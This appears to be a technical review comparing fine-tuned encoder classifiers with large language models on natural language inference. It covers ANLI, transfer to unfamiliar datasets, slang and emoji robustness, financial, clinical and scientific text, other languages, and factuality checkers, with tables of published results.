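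RoBERTa-large is level with OLMo 3 32B in round one but 11 to 12 points behind it in rounds two and three, the two rounds whose items targeted RoBERTa models. Between rounds one and three, RoBERTa-large loses 28 points, but OLMo 3 32B also loses 17 and Qwen2.5-32B loses 14. By this rough measure, about half of RoBERTa's drop comes from items that are harder for all three models. The rest could come from how the workers chose their items, or from a real weakness that the workers found in RoBERTa.

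Very small language models do no better than RoBERTa-large. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six models on round three and reported macro-F1, which should be close to accuracy here because the three labels are about equally common. With no examples, the three smallest models scored 45.5 to 47.0, and the three larger ones, with about 14 to 30 billion weights, scored 60.0 to 61.5. Adding labelled examples to the prompt raised scores by 2.4 to 6.8 points. The best result was 66.8, from Gemma 3 27B with 24 examples. Perez and colleagues chose the best number and length of examples for each model using these same scores, so the gains are probably a little too high.

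Miralles-González and colleagues' method starts from a language model that writes out its reasoning and then a label. For each training pair, the training program samples a group of $G$ replies and gives each one a reward $r_i$ between 0 and 1, depending on its label and format. It then compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Replies with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting far from its starting point. The training uses the model's own explanations, so nobody has to write examples. If every reply in a group gets the same reward, all the $A_i$ are zero and the pair has almost no effect on the model. Miralles-González and colleagues therefore kept only the round-three training pairs that a smaller Qwen model had got wrong on a first pass. They trained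 about 540 million added weights and compressed the original 32 billion, so the finished model needs about 22 GB of graphics memory.

Training raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score on ANLI from 72.2% to 77.1%, about the same as Grok 4.7's. It also raised the model's score on SNLI from 85.0% to 90.2% and on mismatched MNLI from 84.3% to 88.1%, although the training used no pairs from either dataset. These two scores are still below the best classifier scores that Miralles-González and colleagues list, which are 93.1% on SNLI and 91.7% on mismatched MNLI.

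Miralles-González and colleagues also list an earlier system, by Kavumba and colleagues, that learned to output an explanation with each label. The 32-billion-parameter model fails to beat that system's reported scores on four of eleven harder test sets. However, when Miralles-González and colleagues tried to reproduce those scores, they got much lower ones.

The score of the fine-tuned Qwen model splits the ANLI gap into the two effects described earlier, model family and training on labels:

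$$56.1 - 72.2 = (56.1 - 77.1) + (77.1 - 72.2)$$

Training on the labels raised Qwen's score by about five points. The other 21 points are the language model's lead over the classifier when both have trained on ANLI. This lead includes the effects of written reasoning and of size, since Qwen2.5-32B has about ninety times as many weights as RoBERTa-large.

### Why the lead depends on the dataset

The amount of training data explains part of the pattern. The best classifiers lead on SNLI and MNLI, which have hundreds of thousands of training pairs, and small encoders trail badly on RTE, which has few.

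ANLI doesn't fit this explanation, because the RoBERTa-large classifier had 163,000 ANLI pairs and more than a million pairs in total. It seems to have learned less from them that was useful. On SNLI and MNLI, wording that gives away the label helps the classifier, and Miralles-González and colleagues think this is probably why the older supervised models still lead there. Such wording should be much rarer in ANLI, whose test items had all fooled a classifier.

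The remaining difference seems to depend more on what a model learned in pre-training, where model size matters. OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3 32B were trained on the same text, and the larger model scores only half a point higher on MNLI but ten points higher on ANLI. The pattern is milder for Qwen2.5, where going from 7 to 32 billion weights, with both models compressed, adds 3.5 points on MNLI and about 12 on ANLI. MNLI may have little room left for improvement, since the best classifiers and the best language models all score between 88% and 92%.

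The classifiers in the ANLI comparison are also old. Nie and colleagues built their RoBERTa-large model in 2019, and the best RoBERTa-large result that Miralles-González and colleagues list averages only 1.6 points higher. RoBERTa-large is nineteen points behind Qwen3.8-27B, but the best encoders are likely closer. DeBERTaV3 would probably do better than RoBERTa-large, though none of these studies trained it on ANLI.

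## Results on text unlike the training data

An encoder trained on SNLI labels about 93% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, but on some other NLI datasets it does worse than random guessing. Language models' accuracy drops less when the text changes, although training them on SNLI removes part of that advantage. Researchers call test items *in-distribution* if they come from the same source as the training items, and *out-of-distribution* if they come from a different one.

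### Trained on SNLI, tested on eleven other sets

*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) compares three encoders and three commercial language models, all trained on SNLI and tested on other datasets. The encoders were trained on all 550,000 SNLI training pairs, while the language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Cohere's Command R) were fine-tuned on only 10,000 through their developers' services. Each score is an average over five training runs with different random seeds. A bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the results, estimated whether chance could explain each difference from the best encoder.

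Six of the eleven other test sets form a "hard" group: the three ANLI rounds, WANLI, COPA-NLI and INLI-I. The five ordinary sets are the two MNLI sets, SciTail, FEVER-NLI and the rest of INLI. COPA-NLI tests judgements about which of two causes or effects is more likely. For example, one premise is that an item came in bubble wrap, and the hypothesis is that its being fragile explains this better than its being small. The INLI-I hypotheses are conclusions that a text implies but doesn't state. For example, if people whisper about a woman who drops litter on her overgrown lawn, the correct label for "her neighbours dislike how she keeps her property" is entailment.

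All scores are accuracies in per cent, and the last column is the plain average of the eleven sets.

| System | SNLI training pairs | SNLI | Six hard sets | Five ordinary sets | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 550,000 | 92.6 | 42.6 | 76.9 | 58.2 |
| DeBERTa-base | 550,000 | 92.6 | 42.0 | 76.3 | 57.6 |
| DeBERTa-large | 550,000 | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 | 68.7 |
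| Command R | 10,000 | 91.1 | 59.5 | 82.5 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 | 72.9 |

On SNLI itself, the six systems score within two points of each other, with DeBERTa-large first. On the hard sets, DeBERTa-large trails GPT-4o-mini and Command R by about 11 points and Gemini by more than 17. On the ordinary sets, Command R and Gemini lead it by two to three points, and GPT-4o-mini's 0.1-point lead could easily be due to chance.

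The language models' lead on the hard sets comes mostly from ANLI and INLI-I, plus COPA-NLI in Gemini's case. On WANLI, DeBERTa-large scores 61.6%, within about a point of all three language models. On the matched MNLI set, it scores 87.8%, ahead of GPT-4o-mini and Command R and half a point behind Gemini. On ANLI, it averages 43.9%, against 57.4% to 66.1% for the language models. RoBERTa-large scores 29.4% and 28.3% on ANLI rounds two and three, which were written to fool RoBERTa models. Both scores are below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

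### What fine-tuning does to a language model

Stacey and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini before fine-tuning, with three worked examples in the prompt.

| System | SNLI | Six hard sets | Five ordinary sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on SNLI | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, not fine-tuned | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
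| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned on SNLI | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |

Fine-tuning raised the SNLI scores by 7 to 10 points but lowered the average score on the six hard sets by 5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Gemini. About two-thirds of Gemini's loss came from two sets, COPA-NLI, where it fell from 92.3% to 75.8%, and INLI-I, where it fell from 85.1% to 58.8%. GPT-4o-mini lost the most on SciTail, where it fell from 84.6% to 72.6%, and on ANLI round one, where it fell from 77.0% to 66.0%. Both models improved on MNLI, whose crowd workers followed almost the same instructions as SNLI's.

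SNLI's label convention may explain Gemini's drop on INLI-I. SNLI's workers wrote neutral hypotheses that might be true of a photo, so a model trained on their pairs learns to answer "neutral" to plausible but unstated conclusions, which are labeled as entailments in INLI-I.

However, this before-and-after comparison changes two things at once. The worked examples in the prompt included written reasoning, but the fine-tuning did not train the models to reason before answering. Some of the loss could come from dropping the reasoning, especially on COPA-NLI, where the model has to compare two explanations.

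Results for different amounts of training data help to separate the effect of training from the effect of missing reasoning, because none of the fine-tuned versions learned to write out reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on SciTail fell from 84.6% with no fine-tuning to 76.5% after 5,000 SNLI pairs, 72.6% after 10,000 and 69.7% after 20,000. The additional training must have caused the drop from 76.5% to 69.7%. The average on the hard sets was 59.6% or 59.7% at all three sizes, so the loss there came either from the first 5,000 pairs or from the missing reasoning.

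Fine-tuning a language model on NLI data doesn't always hurt its performance on other datasets. When Miralles-González and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on ANLI with reinforcement learning, the model kept writing out its reasoning and also improved on SNLI and MNLI.

The choice of training set also matters. After fine-tuning on 10,000 MNLI pairs instead of SNLI pairs, GPT-4o-mini scored 85.6% on SciTail, one point higher than without fine-tuning, and 91.4% on SNLI, six points higher. MNLI's variety of genres seems to preserve performance on ordinary text. It did not do so on the hard sets, where the average was 56.8% and the score on COPA-NLI was 50.1%, which is chance for its two labels.

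### Choosing better training pairs

Stacey and colleagues tried to undo the damage by replacing 15% of the 10,000 training pairs and keeping the total the same. One method brought in pairs on which a first fine-tuned model was least certain. They measured uncertainty by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is highest when the three label probabilities $p_k$ are equal. These pairs raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the hard sets by 1.5 points over five runs. In a repeat with twenty runs, the gain was 0.9 points, which was statistically significant.

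Selecting training pairs that the model had got wrong didn't help, and these pairs were often mislabelled. The researchers checked 50 of them by hand and judged that 54% had the wrong label, compared with 24% of the uncertain pairs and 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs.

The other approach used new pairs that the language model itself had written on 51 kinds of text, from legal contracts to Shakespeare. The model labelled each pair eight times, and the pair stayed in only if all eight labels matched. Short, simple pairs raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the ordinary sets from 79.6% to 83.3%, about where it had been before fine-tuning, but did not improve its results on the hard sets. Pairs with longer premises, and with hypotheses that drew on several parts of the premise, raised Gemini's average on the hard sets from 65.9% to 68.7%, still eight points below its average without fine-tuning.

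### Why training on one dataset can hurt on others

A model that learns from labelled pairs picks up anything that predicts the label, including patterns that hold only in that dataset or only for some kinds of inference. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, studied one such pattern, the frequency of verbs. For each pair they calculated

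$$\text{bias} = \text{freq}(\text{hypothesis}) - \text{freq}(\text{premise}),$$

where freq is the average frequency in English of the verbs in a text. In four datasets, including RTE and MNLI, the hypothesis had the more common verbs on average when the premise entailed it, and the premise had them when it didn't.

The pattern has a sound basis, because entailment often runs from a specific word to a general one, as from "whisper" to "talk", and general words are more common. Among verb pairs of this kind in WordNet, a dictionary that records such relations, the general verb was about three times as frequent as the specific one. A model biased toward common verbs in the hypothesis will therefore often be right without using the verbs' meanings.

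To see how much models depend on the frequency pattern, Cheng and colleagues split the pairs in Levy/Holt, a dataset of short statements that each have one verb and two names, into those that follow the pattern and those that go against it. They scored each model by the area under the curve, which measures how well the model separates entailed pairs from the rest over all possible cut-offs.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Pairs that follow the pattern | Pairs that go against it | Gap |
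|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | nothing | 74.0 | 61.7 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | MNLI | 72.3 | 58.9 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | RTE | 74.0 | 57.5 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | entailment graphs | 85.2 | 62.5 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | nothing | 73.5 | 65.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | MNLI | 74.1 | 61.9 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | RTE | 73.1 | 61.7 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | entailment graphs | 80.8 | 62.2 | 18.6 |

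The entailment graphs are pairs of statements in which one verb entails the other, and the frequency pattern is far stronger in them than in the other training sets. Fine-tuning on them raised the score by 7 to 11 points on pairs that follow the pattern and changed it by less than three points on pairs that go against it. Averaging the two halves would make this look like better reasoning.

After training on MNLI or RTE, the models gained almost nothing on the first group and lost about three to four points on the second. The loss on unfamiliar items is real but modest, and MNLI's frequency difference is small to begin with. Llama 3 70B, the only large model in the test, changed by about a point in each group after training on the entailment graphs. Nobody ran the test on a model trained on SNLI. Verb frequency could therefore plausibly explain part of the drops in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini,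 but SNLI's label convention and the missing reasoning could each matter more.

Encoders may also fail on unfamiliar text because they have learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and tested it on HANS, a set of machine-generated pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, such as "The judge thanked the clerk" and "The clerk thanked the judge". BERT was right on 97.7% of the entailed pairs but only 32.4% of the others, because it answered "entailment" for most pairs of both kinds.

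They then kept the encoder unchanged and trained a new output layer on its vectors, using labelled pairs from the new dataset. The new layer reached 95.6% accuracy on held-out HANS pairs. The same procedure with shuffled labels reached only 56.2%, so the new layer wasn't just memorising. On SICK, a more ordinary set of about 10,000 sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 87.4%, compared with 60.0% with shuffled labels. The vectors contained the information needed to tell the labels apart, but the old output layer's boundaries were in the wrong places.

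This helps only if you have labels from the new source, because the new layer is trained on them. HANS is also an easy case, since its sentences come from templates and the new layer may have learned features of the templates. The SICK result is stronger evidence than the HANS result.

### Are encoders still a suitable baseline?

Stacey and colleagues' results support the claim that encoders trained only on SNLI transfer worse than language models fine-tuned on a small part of it. This is narrower than their conclusion that encoders are no longer appropriate baselines for research on unfamiliar text.

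In *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned two encoders, RoBERTa-large and a DeBERTa model with 900 million weights, on SNLI, MNLI, ANLI and FEVER together. The table compares these models' ANLI scores with those from the SNLI experiments.

| System | Trained or fine-tuned on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | SNLI | 42.9 | 29.4 | 28.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | four NLI sets | 73.6 | 52.3 | 49.2 |
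| DeBERTa-large | SNLI | 53.2 | 41.5 | 37.1 |
| DeBERTa-XL | four NLI sets | 80.0 | 62.3 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | nothing | 77.0 | 63.9 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | nothing | 79.7 | 71.5 | 67.1 |

RoBERTa-large gained about 25 points on average from the wider training data. DeBERTa-XL averages 67.6%, about the same as GPT-4o-mini and five points behind Gemini. The comparison is rough because the four-set scores are for ANLI's validation items and DeBERTa-XL had only one training run.

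The four sets include ANLI's own training pairs, so these scores are in-distribution. They show that an encoder trained on all the public data can be a serious competitor on ANLI, but not that it can handle unfamiliar text. A fair comparison of transfer would require training an encoder on several NLI sets and testing it against language models on a source left out of the training. This comparison would also be the most useful to developers, who would normally train an encoder on everything available. Parrish and colleagues tested their encoders on new sources, including their own corpus of sentences that take some fact for granted, but they included no large language models.

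A test set counted as "hard" if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. ANLI round one qualified only because fine-tuning cut GPT-4o-mini's score there from 77.0% to 66.0%, so the definition itself accounts for part of the average loss on the hard sets. Without round one, that loss is 4.0 points instead of 5.1.

The grouping doesn't explain the encoders' deficit, though, because DeBERTa-large is also 6 to 10 points behind the language models when averaged over all eleven sets. The three ANLI rounds, written to fool encoders, explain some of it. On the other eight sets, DeBERTa-large averages 69.5%, against 72.1% for GPT-4o-mini, 74.7% for Command R and 75.5% for Gemini. This lead of two and a half to six points is more realistic than one of 11 to 17. The language models may also have seen some of the test sets during pre-training, as Stacey and colleagues acknowledge, and that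 could account for a good part of a lead this small.

But a small encoder can generalise better than a much larger language model, at least one from 2024, when both learn from the same data. *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* (2025) compared multilingual encoders and language models trained on the same data, using tasks that were new to them. On XNLI, an NLI test in many languages, the encoder mDeBERTa, with 276 million weights, beat Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 70B by about six points.

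Results on a single unfamiliar dataset can also mislead. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo 2, on up to 128 pairs from SNLI or MNLI and tested them on seven other sets at many points during training. A model that is good at the training task tends to be better everywhere, so they first removed that effect. For each dataset $d$ they fitted a curve $f_d$ that predicts the score on $d$ from the in-distribution score, and kept what was left over:

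$$e_d = s_d - f_d(s_{\text{in}})$$

They then correlated the residuals for each pair of datasets. If handling unfamiliar text were one general skill, a model that did unexpectedly well on one dataset should also do so on others. They found no consistent pattern, since the same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another.

The ranking of two models can flip from one test set to another. After training on SNLI, OPT 30B scored 76.8% on SciTail and OLMo 2 32B scored 60.7%. On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with nearly the same words, OPT scored 49.7%, which is chance on these two-label tests, and OLMo 2 scored 69.6%. These language models were trained on very few pairs, and encoders trained on half a million might give more consistent results, but using several test sets is safer than using one.

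### Slang, emoji and filler words

The text can also change while its source stays the same. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* uses four altered versions of the SNLI and MNLI development pairs. The first replaces formal phrases with slang, such as "going to" with "gonna". The second replaces words with emoji, and the third adds a filler such as "no cap" or "tbh" to the end of the hypothesis. The fourth makes all three changes. None of the changes is meant to affect the correct label.

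The table gives the accuracy that each system lost, in points, and the accuracy that remained after all three changes.

| System | Dataset | Slang | Emoji | Filler | All three | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | SNLI | 1.1 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 13.2 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | SNLI | 0.3 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 11.0 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | SNLI | 0.6 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 81.6 |
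| ELECTRA-small | MNLI | 0.7 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 76.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | MNLI | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 81.5 |

GPT-4o-mini's score dropped the least in almost every case, and it overtook ELECTRA-small, which had scored higher on the original SNLI pairs. RoBERTa-large dropped more but started with a large lead, so it ended about level with GPT-4o-mini on SNLI and still six points ahead on MNLI. A smaller drop therefore doesn't always mean a better system for informal text.

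Emoji and fillers cause errors in different ways. ELECTRA's vocabulary has no emoji, so its tokenizer replaces each one with the same "unknown" token, and the encoder never receives the word the emoji stands for. This happened in 93.6% of the emoji pairs. RoBERTa can represent any character, but it splits emoji into several fragments that seem to carry little meaning.

The fillers reach the encoder intact, but they never appear in SNLI's training pairs, and they affected ELECTRA-small's predictions. When a filler was present, the model labelled 17% of the neutral pairs and 14% of the entailed pairs as contradictions, compared with 9% and 4% when an emoji was present.

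Two repairs together removed almost all of the loss. Retraining the classifier with altered copies of about half the training pairs worked best against fillers. Turning emoji and slang back into ordinary words and deleting the fillers before classification worked best against emoji. With both repairs, ELECTRA-small scored 88.9% on the SNLI pairs with all three changes, seven points above GPT-4o-mini. It scored 82.1% on the MNLI pairs, where its lead was too small to rule out chance. RoBERTa-large reached 92.9% on SNLI and 90.2% on MNLI. Accuracy on the original pairs barely changed.

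The test favoured the repairs, because they used the same word lists as the alterations. The program that deleted fillers had a list of all nine, and the classifiers had been retrained on the same substitutions used in the test. Real users invent new slang and combine emoji in ways that no list covers, so the repairs would probably recover less on real messages. The losses would probably be smaller too, since few people replace every third noun with an emoji and end each sentence with "no cap".

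## Results in specialist fields, other languages and claim checking

Which kind of system does better depends on the specialist field. Fine-tuned encoders are about 15 points ahead on sentences from scientific papers. Language models lead on clinical trial reports, and in a test on financial text, the largest language model beat the best encoder by four points. Trained models of moderate size and the largest language models do equally well at checking a generated sentence against its source. Many of the language models in these comparisons date from 2023 or 2024, so current ones may do better.

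### Finance

*FinNLI* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) took its premises from company annual reports, filings with the US securities regulator and transcripts of calls with investors. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the hypotheses, and three annotators with finance backgrounds labelled each of the 3,304 test pairs. In one example, the premise describes a company with stable cash flow but a shrinking market share and rising costs, and the hypothesis is that the company is likely facing increasing financial pressure. The correct label is entailment, although the word "pressure" does not appear in the premise.

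Llama wrote all 16,200 training pairs, and nobody checked their labels. The experts disagreed with the generated label on about 23% of the test pairs. The error rate in the training data is probably lower, because the test set deliberately includes pairs for which an existing NLI classifier predicted a different label from the generated one.

| System | Weights | Trained on FinNLI | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
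| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | no | 78.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | no | 74.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | yes | 74.6 |
| BART-large, trained on MNLI first | 406 million | yes | 74.2 |
| BART-large, trained on MNLI only | 406 million | no | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | no | 71.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 255 million | yes | 69.8 |
| DeBERTaV3, trained on MNLI and SNLI | 304 million | no | 69.5 |

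Llama 3.1 70B was the only language model clearly ahead of RoBERTa-large, and its lead comes entirely from the hypotheses that Llama generated. On the 2,057 test pairs with GPT-4's hypotheses, Llama scored 77.3 and RoBERTa-large 77.5. On the 1,247 pairs with Llama's own hypotheses, Llama scored 78.8 and RoBERTa-large 71.9. Magomere and colleagues suggest that Llama may be biased towards its own text, but that could explain only the 1.5-point rise in Llama's score, not the 5.6-point drop in RoBERTa-large's. One possible cause of the drop is that RoBERTa-large learned Llama's labelling mistakes along with its style, and the experts had corrected those mistakes in the test set.

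Extra training on financial text hardly helped. FiLM, a RoBERTa-base model further pre-trained on financial documents, scored 70.1, against 69.8 for plain RoBERTa-base. FinMA 7B, a language model tuned on financial tasks, scored 23.2, well below the 34.9 of the general model it was built on.

Some of the answers still counted as errors may be defensible because the pairs are ambiguous. Llama 3.1 70B scored 82.5 on pairs that all three annotators labelled alike and with high confidence, and 67.2 on the rest. Magomere and colleagues reviewed 60 of its mistakes and judged 44% of the pairs to be ambiguous. In the clear mistakes, the model most often relied on an assumption the premise didn't state.

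### Clinical trials and radiology

Most of the clinical work uses NLI4CT, a dataset built from reports of breast cancer trials. The premise is one section of a report, such as the eligibility criteria, or the matching sections of two reports. The hypothesis is a statement about the trial, and the label is either entailment or contradiction. The dataset has only 1,700 training pairs.

SemEval, a yearly series of shared tests for language systems, held a contest on NLI4CT in 2024. Gema, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, got an F1 of 77.5 from GPT-4 with no examples, the fifth-best F1 in the contest. GPT-4 tied for first place when the organisers averaged F1 with two measures of how well its answers held up when the statements changed. The group's best fine-tuned model, with 7 billion weights, had a slightly higher F1 of 78.2. Another entry, *UniBuc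 at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, found that generative models did much better than BERT-type ones and suggested that BERT-type models lack the reasoning ability the task needs. The small training set and long premises could also explain part of that gap.

*Impact de l'affinage de modèles génératifs pour l'inférence en langue naturelle* (Kebdi, Longuépée and colleagues, 2026) compared three uses of the same two language models on the 500 test items of the original NLI4CT. The table shows the best macro-F1 for each use, averaged over three runs.

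| Model | No examples | Two examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 64.6 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion weights | 73.3 | 77.3 | 79.2 |

The fine-tuned Phi-4 scored within a point of the best earlier result, 80.0, which came from a combination of several models. Fine-tuning gave the highest scores, but its lead over prompting with two well-chosen examples may be due to chance. A paired test, which compares two systems item by item, gave p-values of 0.067 for Qwen and 0.227 for Phi-4.

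The wording of the prompt can matter as much as training. Kebdi and colleagues also used NLI4PR, in which the premise is a trial's eligibility criteria and the hypothesis is a patient's description. Phi-4 scored 62.9 when the prompt asked for "entailment" or "contradiction" and 76.1 when it asked whether the patient was eligible. Phi-4's best score after fine-tuning was 76.9. In *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2025) estimate that, after accounting for the choice of model and fine-tuning, the type of prompt explains 44% of the remaining variation in NLI4CT scores.

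Kebdi and colleagues didn't test an encoder. In *Enhancing Clinical Trial Analysis through Large Language Models*, Chandrasegaran and Htait (2026) compared older transformer baselines with general-purpose language models that reason before answering, such as Qwen-32B. The reasoning models did better on NLI4CT and also beat the best previously reported results, without fine-tuning on the task.

Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi (2026), in *Assessing the Difficulty of Inference Types in Natural Language Inference*, labelled NLI4CT items with 17 types of inference. Items that need logical inference lowered the scores of three Qwen models, while items that need numerical inference lowered those of Flan-T5-XL and Mixtral.

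On one clinical dataset, however, BioBERT, an encoder pre-trained on biomedical text, was far more accurate than Llama 3 70B, at 80.2% compared with 53.6%. The dataset, CliniFact, comes from *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models* and has 1,970 claims about trial results, each linked to a scientific publication.

The evidence on radiology reports comes from older models. In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, first released in 2022 and 2023. Both did better than the other language models in the study, and BERT-type classifiers needed large numbers of labelled samples to match them. Even with these older models available, a hospital with few labelled reports would have had little reason to train a BERT-type classifier.

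### Scientific papers

Scientific NLI labels a pair of sentences from the same paper as entailment, reasoning (one sentence gives the cause or condition for the other), contrasting or neutral. The training sets were labelled automatically using linking phrases. For example, if the second of two adjacent sentences began with "However", the pair was labelled "contrasting" and the phrase was then deleted. Neutral pairs are sentences from different places in the paper.

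*A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (Shaik, Sadat and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set of 2,400 sentence pairs from psychology, engineering and public health. Three experts labelled each candidate pair, and the test set includes only those on which their label matched the automatic one. The encoders trained on about 229,000 pairs from computer science papers. The language models got either no examples or four, one per label.

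| System | Labelled pairs available | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SciBERT (encoder pre-trained on scientific text) | about 229,000 | 78.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 229,000 | 78.1 |
| BERT-base | about 229,000 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 62.7 |
| Phi-3, 14 billion weights | 4 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 50.3 |

The encoders have a large lead in all three fields, even though none of the training pairs came from those fields. Phi-3 scored only about a point higher with 12 examples than with 4, and slightly lower with 16 than with 12.

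Part of the encoders' lead may come from clues in the wording. SciBERT scored 56.5 when it saw only the second sentence of each pair, down from 78.2 with both. That was still more than twice the chance level, and it beat GPT-4o given both sentences but no examples. Some of what the encoders learned must therefore be a link between the style of the second sentence and the label. Shaik and colleagues, however, conclude from the drop that the dataset has no clues of this kind in its wording.

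### Other languages

There is less evidence for other languages, and it is more favourable to encoders. *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models*, which reports mDeBERTa's six-point lead on the multilingual NLI test XNLI, also covers tasks outside NLI. On XStoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story, the encoder XLM-R Large scored 78.8%, 10.5 points above the best language model, Llama 3.1 70B. On XCOPA, a test of causes and effects, the best encoders beat every language model with fewer than 9 billion weights, as well as one of the two largest language models.

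A multilingual encoder can also help a language model directly. In *Utilizing Multilingual Encoders to Improve Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), the language model receives information from several layers of an encoder through a connection trained only on English data. Average XNLI accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 70.4% for an existing baseline. The gain was larger on Sinhala news classification, from 71.7% to 75.9%.

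Fine-tuned models differ widely in how well they handle new languages. *When Scale Meets Diversity* (2025) fine-tuned several smaller models on X-Fact, a multilingual set of claims to verify. XLM-R had a macro-F1 of 57.7 on the main test set and 43.2 on languages absent from the fine-tuning data. mT5, an encoder-decoder model, scored 47.6 and 19.2. When only its output layer was trained on the labels, XLM-R still scored 41.3 on the new languages, so most of its ability to transfer across languages came from pre-training.

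Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a fine-tuned multilingual encoder with a 2026 language model on XNLI, so a developer working in a particular language would have to run one.

### Checking generated text against a source

Language models still add claims that their sources don't support. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% in October 2026 on a leaderboard run by Vectara, which sells search and question-answering tools.

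An NLI classifier can catch unsupported claims in generated text. The source document is the premise and the generated sentence is the hypothesis. If the classifier labels the pair "entailment", the sentence counts as supported. "Contradiction" counts as unsupported, and so does "neutral", because a sentence that might be true but has no basis in the source is an invention.

Many encoders can read only about 500 word pieces at a time, so a checker often has to split a long document into passages $d_1, \dots, d_m$. It scores the claim $c$ against each passage and keeps the best match:

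$$\text{support}(c) = \max_i P(\text{entailment} \mid d_i, c)$$

Checking a claim against each passage separately goes wrong when the claim combines facts from two passages, because neither passage supports all of it. A summary of several sentences needs a score for each sentence, but averaging those scores can hide one false sentence among several true ones.

Early checkers used ordinary entailment models or question answering. AlignScore, from 2023, learned from several related tasks at once. MiniCheck followed in 2024, with a small model that learned from synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims and matched GPT-4. The MiniCheck researchers also created LLM-AggreFact, which pools 11 sets of human-labelled claims. Its ranking uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects:

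$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{supported accepted} + \text{unsupported rejected}\right)$$

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* reports that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B took first place from much larger models, including Llama 3.1 405B, the model its training data came from. The leaderboard score is the plain average over the 11 datasets, and guessing gives 50%.

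By November 2026, Jev and similar models, known as decision models, held the top places. These models generate no text. The table gives Hobbs and Hinson's figures for the six best published systems, their own product GauntletScore, and a large general-purpose language model on its own. AggreFact-CNN pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, and WiCE pairs Wikipedia claims with their cited sources.

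| System | Weights | Average of 11 sets | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | three models combined | 79.5 | 76.5 | 81.9 |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5 | 67.6 | 87.1 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0 | 67.3 | 85.8 |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7 | 65.5 | 87.1 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | not public | 78.7 | 67.2 | 83.9 |
| d1-ultra | not public | 78.5 | 63.9 | 82.7 |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8 | 67.8 | 85.1 |
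| Large language model alone, on a 2,992-claim sample | not public | 79.6 | 75.0 | 80.7 |

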